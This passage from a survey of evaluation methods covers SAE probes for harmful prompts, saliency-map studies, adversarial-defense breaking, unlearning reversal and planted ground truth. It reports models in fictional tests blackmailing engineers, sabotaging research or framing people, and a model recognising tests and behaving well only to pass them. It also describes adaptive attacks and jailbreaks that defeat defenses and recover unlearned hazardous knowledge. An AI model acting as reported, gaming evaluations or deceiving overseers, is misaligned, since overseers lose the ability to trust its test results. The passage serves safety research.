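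A safety score can partly measure capability, as happens with some measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. For each model, the Brier score, where lower is better, is the calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The calibration error is zero for both, so the first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the p(1 − p) term.

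The 40% cutoff is rough. The Chatbot Arena ranking had a measured correlation of 62%, but even if the 26 models were independent, that would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Many of the models belong to the same families, which makes the estimates less certain.

A benchmark may be relevant to safety even if it correlates highly with capability. Avoiding misconceptions, for example, may matter for safety and also improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on something else in such cases, because larger models will probably fix the problem anyway. A correlation across models also does not refute a technique that raises one model's safety score without making it more capable. They accept that comparisons on a fixed model can be valid, but doubt that developers will stick to them. One version of the bias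 benchmark BBQ has a 77% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included this version only as a contrast to the real test, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can change as models do. ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, consists of examples chosen because the best models of its time got them wrong. It may have measured a weakness separate from capability then, but its correlation with capability was 81.5% among the 2024 models. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation and that developers recheck it as training methods change.

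## Testing a method on a task someone needs done

A comparison with a baseline shows which of two methods does a job better, but not whether anyone needs the job done. Wu and colleagues took their steering concepts from descriptions of SAE features, so even a clear win for SAEs would not have shown that anyone wanted those concepts in a model's answers. A downstream test starts with a question someone needs answered. For example, a hospital wants to know whether a program that grades knee X-rays relies on a tag printed on some of the images, or a company wants to know which prompts come from people trying to cause harm. The right answers don't depend on any theory about saliency maps or features, so a method can't succeed just by scoring well on a measure designed for it.

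### Looking for faults with saliency maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, each with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The team chose these from methods that had done relatively well on randomization tests, so the study shows how much methods that do well on that check help users.

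The sound classifier got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map. Participants gave a classifier trained on random labels a 1 or a 2, and they also rejected one whose final layer had random weights. But they rejected these classifiers mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without a map.

Another classifier had a fault that the maps should have exposed. The team had trained it on photographs in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The test photographs used the same backgrounds, so the classifier's predictions did little to reveal the fault. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people recommended the classifier. Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how people would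 have rated the classifier without them.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the task with a neural network in place of the human testers. The network detected the faults more than 95% of the time from the predictions but only 50% to 65% of the time from saliency maps. A simulation like this can show researchers, before they recruit anyone, that people could do the task without an explanation, but it can't show what a person would notice in a saliency map.

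A second study of human testers included a group without explanations. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people and told some of them which irrelevant signals a classifier might be using. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third group saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The median ratings were:

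| Explanation | Sound classifier, not told | Flawed classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Flawed classifier, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about the signals, each kind of explanation lowered the flawed classifier's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the training images lowered the sound classifier's rating just as much. Only people who had TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the flawed classifier, and TCAV can't help anyone who doesn't think to test the right concept.

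The maps also raised false alarms. The team trained one classifier of hand X-rays to rely on a hospital tag and confirmed that another ignored it. They then compared each classifier's gradient maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for the classifier that used the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected both. On tagged photographs of dogs, the classifier that ignored the tag scored higher than the one that used it, 0.76 to 0.71.

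*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown signals. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person may not notice it.

### Detecting harmful requests with SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing SAEs on a downstream task. They wanted a task "that can be described without making any reference to interpretability", and chose detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Each prompt's label depended on the user's intent, not on whether the model refused.

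They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts in particular, because a probe limited to a few SAE features is less likely than an ordinary one to pick up patterns that match the labels only by accident.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to answer what it should refuse. They also put alarming text inside harmless requests, such as requests to count its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests.

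A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the best single SAE feature could not even fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features fit the training prompts and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped for an advantage.

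Wang and colleagues found that similar probes could fail badly on new datasets, but this does not necessarily contradict the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues reported. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on disguised harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded alarming, so phrasing was a less reliable clue to harm. Their score also depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. A monitor needs a cutoff as well, and one chosen on familiar prompts can misclassify many new ones even when the ranking is nearly perfect.

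The SAEs did help prepare the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### Whether it was the right task

Smith and colleagues decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the decision. They also cited the steering results, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, and the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, such as investigating mysterious failures.

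They had also become less sure that even an ideal SAE should win on this task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The accidental patterns in the data may also have features of their own, in which case using fewer features would not protect against them.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in an online discussion of the results that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test of interpretability would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Marks had co-written earlier work that did this with a classifier that read biographies and relied on gender. The researchers removed the gender features without needing labeled data that isolated gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well,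 and Marks agreed this suggested the task had been easier than it seemed.

Another commenter objected that the datasets use a human concept of harmful intent, while an SAE may have found a slightly different concept that the model uses. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision was based on several failed tasks and on known flaws in SAEs. He also thought that SAEs should work for detecting harmful intent if people justify them by their usefulness, and that a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

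One of the team's experiments largely avoids the objection about using only a few concepts. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's complete reconstruction of the activations, so the probe could use all the features at once. It scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information that mattered for generalizing.

Part of the failure may be fixable. The original SAEs were not trained on conversations between users and the model, and further training on such data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training would remove. Researchers can at least rerun a scored task when the method improves.

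### What the team did next

In September 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's new approach, in which each project should have a real goal and a "proxy task". Researchers can run and measure the proxy task today, and success on it would be evidence of progress toward the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only when those fail.

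The team applied this standard to its own past work. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any particular use, so higher accuracy was weak evidence of what SAEs could do. The team thinks it would have struggled to reach a confident decision about SAEs without testing them on tasks.

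Some people object to using tasks as the standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require extra resources but have to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, even if other work produced more understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them.

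This is a good argument against demanding an application from every early idea. It is weaker against the team's actual proposal, under which a proxy task can be a prediction that might turn out false. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Newton could not have foreseen satellites, but astronomers could check his theory against the orbits of planets. The proposal also allows some untested exploration, though the suggested limit of about two weeks may be too short for some ideas.

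Other teams have continued to work on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a new type of SAE and describes SAEs in general as having become a valuable tool.

### Training on cases like the test

Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they train a model to behave better and then measure the improvement with a test. Developers need a model that behaves well in use, including in situations nobody has listed.

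Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 kinds of situation. A test covers 50 of them, and the model misbehaves in 10, or 20%. The developer trains the model on those 50 kinds until it behaves well in all of them. The test now shows 0%, but an audit of the other 950 kinds would find misbehavior in 190 of them, the same 20% rate as before training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional situations where the models could pursue a goal by unethical means such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI avoided such behavior in similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its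 values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data.

But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test stops detecting the misbehavior while most of it remains.

They then tried training data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This brought the rate on the original test down to the same level with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model did best on an older version of the audit. The low rate also depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate on the original test was 19%.

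Whether a test is independent depends on the training data. A low score on the blackmail test meant little after training on the first dataset, which closely resembled the test, but was much better evidence after training on the advice data, which was very different from it. The test was also very different from a collection of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In another experiment, training on that collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An audit can also gradually lose its independence if developers keep choosing the training data that does best on it.

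Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differed in many other ways.

### Tasks that nobody can run

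Developers most want to know whether a highly capable model would do something catastrophic if it had a real opportunity. They can't safely give it that opportunity, and the models that worry them most don't exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges in *Teaching Claude why* that its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, and a substitute can stop working as models change. Google DeepMind describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehavior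 rose to about 8%.

The 8% only indirectly measures how the model would behave in real use. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. Changing the activations might also have caused some of the misbehavior, a problem Google DeepMind points out with this kind of experiment. Subtracting random directions of the same size, much as in amnesic probing, would help rule this out.

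A substitute can also be too easy from the start. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly writes that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people without writing this.

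## Attacking a defense with its design in view

A claim that a defense is robust covers every input an attacker could choose, including those nobody has tried, because attackers choose inputs to make the defense fail. A program that grades X-rays, by contrast, only has to handle the patients who come in.

Researchers learned from adversarial examples how hard such claims are to test. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Anyone who proposes a defense states a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change an image. A common threat model gives the attacker full access to the network and lets them change each color value by up to 8 steps on a 256-step scale, too little for most people to notice. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly no matter how the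 attacker changes them within that limit.

Nobody can measure a classifier's true accuracy under attack by trying every allowed change. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. An attack searches for a version that the classifier gets wrong. If the search fails, either no such version exists or the search missed it. A fixed list of attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on the true accuracy, and a new attack can lower that bound but not raise it.

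Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another attack fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy, but an attacker can use whichever works on a given image, so the classifier's true accuracy under attack is 0%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) suggest scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

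### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One method adds an extra class to the classifier and trains it to assign adversarial examples to that class. They first attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten digits and tested the resulting images on the defended one. It flagged 98.5% of them and labeled half of the rest correctly, so only 7 or 8 attempts in 1,000 succeeded. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended classifier, and it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those used against the undefended one.

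The 98.5% figure was accurate, but it measured only how well the network had learned to recognize images that fool an undefended classifier. Once the attack also had to avoid the extra class, it produced different images, which the figure did not cover.

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors in this way. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even when the attacker did not know a detector was in place, six did much worse than their inventors had believed.

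The defenses had passed their original evaluations largely because those evaluations used weak attacks. One popular attack came from a paper meant to demonstrate a mathematical property of networks, and it was not designed to be strong. A detector that caught 99% of adversarial examples from such attacks caught only 81% from a stronger one, and it flagged 28% of ordinary images in the process.

Many of the evaluations also used only the MNIST digits. One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in a real MNIST image and slightly above zero in an altered one. The difference disappeared on color photographs.

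### Gradient masking

Stronger attacks became standard after that, and new defenses appeared to withstand them. These attacks alter an image in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, to make the right answer less likely.

A defense can stop such an attack by making the gradient useless without removing the images that the classifier gets wrong, which is called gradient masking. For example, a classifier's confidence in the right answer might depend on a single pixel and fall from 90% to 40% as the pixel's brightness rises from 100 to 110. A defense rounds the brightness to the nearest ten before it reaches the classifier. If the pixel starts at 102, slight changes make no difference, because 101, 102 and 103 all become 100. The gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. But a brightness of 106 becomes 110,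 and confidence drops to 40%. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find this image, only four brightness levels away, by using the gradient of the classifier without the rounding.

Rounding is one cause of masking. Randomness inside the defense has a similar effect because the gradient differs each time the program calculates it. Very long calculations can also make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

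Athalye and his co-authors looked at nine defenses that the 2018 ICLR conference had accepted, all of which claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed around the masking defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models that the original papers had set. The results for four of the defenses, one of them in two versions, were:

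| Defense | Accuracy in the original evaluation (%) | Accuracy against an attack designed for it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoding each color value as a row of zeros and ones | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60 | 0 |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8 | 0 |
| Shifting the image toward more typical ones | 46 | 9 |

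Adversarial training, which trains a network to label adversarial examples correctly, was one of the two defenses whose claims held up. It had 47% accuracy under attack. The other was a variant of it that had claimed much less. Adding the recoding defense to adversarial training lowered its accuracy under attack to 30%.

The defenses passed their original evaluations because the attacks malfunctioned. Someone who sees only the final accuracy can't tell a malfunctioning attack from a robust classifier. Some of the teams had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. The team that proposed random resizing had called one "computationally impossible".

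Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has broken down. One is that an outsider's attack works better than an attack with full access, since an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. Others are that some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit, that one large step works better than many small ones, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. The first sign was already visible in the paper on recoding, where the reported accuracy was 80% against an attack with full access but 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network.

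### Thirteen defenses that had adaptive tests

Researchers took the advice, and the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defenses from the leading conferences and got past every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses in general would fail. But they reported results for every defense they had initially picked, and twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defenses replied and confirmed the findings.

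This time the problem was that the adaptive attacks were weak. Authors often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others gave the attack a goal it could fully achieve without fooling the defense. Tramèr and his co-authors needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

One of the thirteen defenses keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump unpredictably after tiny changes to the image. Its inventors intended these jumps to disrupt the gradient that attacks follow. They ran their own attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr's team averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

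Another case is more worrying, because the defense's authors "seemed to have done everything right" and the team at first expected the defense to hold. It has a separate detector for each class and rejects an image unless the detector for the predicted class agrees with the classifier. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker needs to fool only the classifier and the dog detector. The authors had written an adaptive attack for this design, but after fooling the classifier, it also raised the scores of the other detectors, which used up part of the permitted change to the image unnecessarily. Correcting this reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

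The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### What it means to survive an attack

Showing that a defense is robust requires ruling out every attack, so a single successful attack is enough to break it. A successful attack also produces images that anyone can test on the classifier. A failed attack is weaker evidence because it may only reflect a poor attempt.

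Carlini and Wagner came close to making this mistake themselves. One of their ten detectors runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. Their first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had they stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly good. They found that their goal was badly scaled for the search, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. (They still thought this was the best of the ten, because on color photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people could not see these either.)

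A computer can score this check by testing whether the image is within the limit and whether the classifier got it wrong, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds plausible. But the test has to change with each defense. Researchers can shuffle the labels for a new probe much as they did for the last one, but they can't rely on the attack that broke the last defense to expose the flaws in the next. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

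Tramèr's team compared their hand-designed attacks with AutoAttack, then the best automatic suite of attacks. AutoAttack's creators had run it on four of the same defenses, and it only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. It could not handle many of the other defenses, including those that reject suspicious images. The team concluded that no automated tool would ever be able to evaluate defenses comprehensively. AI agents that break published defenses now cast doubt on that prediction.

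Breaking a defense refutes its claimed accuracy, but the idea behind it may still have some value. One of the thirteen defenses erases random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Under attack, the full defense's accuracy fell to about 15%. Its classifier, which was trained on reconstructed images, kept at least 10% accuracy under attack even without the reconstruction step, whereas classifiers with ordinary training usually drop to zero.

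Some defenses come with a mathematical proof, which can cover every permitted change at once. Athalye's team left two such defenses out of its study for this reason. But a proof applies only to the threat model it assumes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defense yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness, and scalability to large models. Adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and does not protect against kinds of change the network has not trained on.

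### Removed knowledge and hidden knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained language model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually test it by asking the model questions. A model that used to answer well and now only guesses may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it without expressing it. The difference matters most when a developer releases the weights, because anyone can then train the model further and might recover knowledge that is still there.

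Light retraining can show whether unlearning removed facts from a model or only hid them, provided that the retraining does not teach the missing facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used sets of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of different historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on that fifth must therefore come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

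For knowledge from the model's original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. To check that the retraining was not teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It reached only 31.2% accuracy, where guessing gives about 25%.

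In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) largely reversed unlearning with even less data. RMU, a leading unlearning method, had lowered a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining the model on ten examples unrelated to those questions raised the score to 61.6%.

As with other attacks, an unlearning method can pass this test without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The choice of facts also matters. When they first taught a model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing. A benchmark using inserted facts can therefore make unlearning look much more durable than it is for knowledge from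 the original training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining can still undo the effects of current unlearning methods, and that the reason is poorly understood. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) propose that this happens because unlearning mostly changes directions in the activations that are shared with harmless text, and retraining restores those directions. Their method avoids changing the shared directions. After retraining, the drop in the model's probability of giving the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five rival methods.

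They also tried an adaptive attack that used knowledge of the method, but it did no better than ordinary retraining. The record on image classifiers is a reason to be cautious about this result. An attacker who knows the design can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does no better may just be weak. The team also ran the adaptive attack with the settings it had tuned for ordinary retraining.

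Other researchers try to keep a model from learning the material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best methods applied afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering's advantage over RMU grows with model size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training. Undoing this took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million for RMU.

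Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. At about a billion parameters, the counts were:

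| Method | Retraining needed (million tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering alone | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 |

These figures measure how much training a model needs to learn medicine, not whether the knowledge was hidden in it. The model with filtering alone had never seen the removed documents, but it caught up faster than the one treated with RMU. So quick recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, which is why Deeb and Roger tested on facts that a model could not learn from the retraining.

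Suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion in the model's original training. The protection lasted longer on medical questions, where the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after retraining equal to 0.08% of the original training.

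## Planting a known answer for the method to find

When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays, they knew exactly what it had learned, so they could measure how much of it an unlearning method removed. The birthdays are an example of planted ground truth. Usually nobody can mark an explanation of a network right or wrong, because nobody knows how the network works. Researchers who planted the answer themselves can count how often a method finds it. (They can also plant a distractor and see whether a method mistakes it for the answer, as one team did with probes that learn without labels.)

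The birthdays also show how this check can mislead. Unlearning looked much more durable on them than on facts from the model's original training.

Researchers can plant features in artificial data, build a network that runs a known algorithm, or train an ordinary network to behave in a certain way. The more realistic the system, the less they know about the answer. They know every feature of the artificial data and every step of the algorithm, but when they train a language model to flatter its users, they don't know how it produces the flattery.

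### Testing a benchmark with known features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to show that SAEs can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used them to test SAE benchmarks. Developers use SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, to choose between designs that often differ only slightly. If its scores are random or wrong, they will adopt changes that don't help.

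The audit covered six measures. Four resemble tests described earlier: probing with a few features, a larger version of this with the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, automatic descriptions of features, and a test of editing facts called RAVEL. The other two remove features and look at the effect on a probe:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) might start with a probe for profession, trained on data in which all the doctors are men. The probe may then rely on gender. SCR removes the N features most closely associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves on balanced data.
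- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several professions. It removes the N features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the others.

Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed, which determines choices such as which examples the test uses. Any spread in the scores was therefore noise. For probing with one feature, the standard deviation was 0.009.

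If the test is run once on each of two SAEs, both scores contain noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the difference must exceed 2.78 times this amount to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the 1.96 times that would be enough if s were known exactly. The smallest reliable difference is therefore 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93 × s. For one-feature probing this is 0.035, so if a new design scores 0.75 and an old one 0.72, the difference may be due to chance.

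| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 0.04 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

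These thresholds account only for noise from running the test. Retraining the same design from a different random start produces a different SAE, which adds more noise. Chanin trained four similar designs three times each and scored them on 34 versions of the measures. Only seven versions reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those just measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-feature probing, a different design scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

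Scores should also rise as an SAE trains, because training is meant to improve it. In a comparison of four very different SAEs, SCR and TPP scores fell during training when N was 500, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of N = 10.

The artificial data can show whether TPP and SCR scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations built from 16,384 known features and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. At N = 10, TPP scores had almost no relation to this match (a rank correlation of −0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The audit recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

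Probing scores were generally higher for SAEs whose directions better matched the true features, but they could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. When the probe could use 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting a single true feature, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also planted a fault in a real SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each feature still responded to the right texts but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The probing score and the score for automatic descriptions did not detect the fault, because they depend only on when a feature is active. The first went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the second stayed at 0.790. Three other measures did detect it. SCR and TPP, the two discredited measures, dropped to about zero, and RAVEL, whose score varies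 much less from run to run, dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

How well SCR tracks the true match depends partly on the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often the planted features occurred and how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with the true match at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which version of the data most resembles a language model, so this variation is another reason to distrust SCR.

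### Networks that run a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. For each position in a text, one example program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the resulting network, one layer writes a 1 for every "x" and a 0 for every other letter, and the next layer averages these numbers over the text so far. A correct explanation of the network must describe these two steps. The network represents each letter by 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the 1 or 0, and one holds the share.

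Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and each quantity is stored separately, whereas networks trained on data pack many features into the same activations. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that networks as unusual as Tracr's are a poor basis for developing methods. They trained 86 small transformers to run known algorithms, 85 taken from Tracr programs and one from a simplified account of how a language model completes sentences such as "Ben gave it to".

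The researchers train a network to implement a known algorithm, using the same activation swaps that test for causal abstraction. They assign each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they copy that part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalize the network unless its answer changes as the algorithm's would if the matching variable were swapped.

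An earlier form of this training did not constrain the unassigned parts of the network, and some of them began to influence the answer. The network then responded correctly to every swap the researchers tried, even though it was not running only the intended algorithm. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalized any change in the answer. They trained each network until it passed both tests every time. Setting unassigned activations to zero still changed some answers, so the planted algorithm may not fully describe the networks. However, many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

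They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Two of the methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had seemed about equally good in earlier tests on circuits that people had identified by hand. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

ACDC intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, while subnetwork probing relies on gradients. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test. Planting a known answer may therefore have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage it would not have on an ordinary network. However, another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

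Gupta and colleagues present their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on a tiny network with one task will not succeed on a large language model. This is true only if the tiny network is easier for the method in every way that matters. The small gradients might make it harder for some methods.

### Rediscovering trojans

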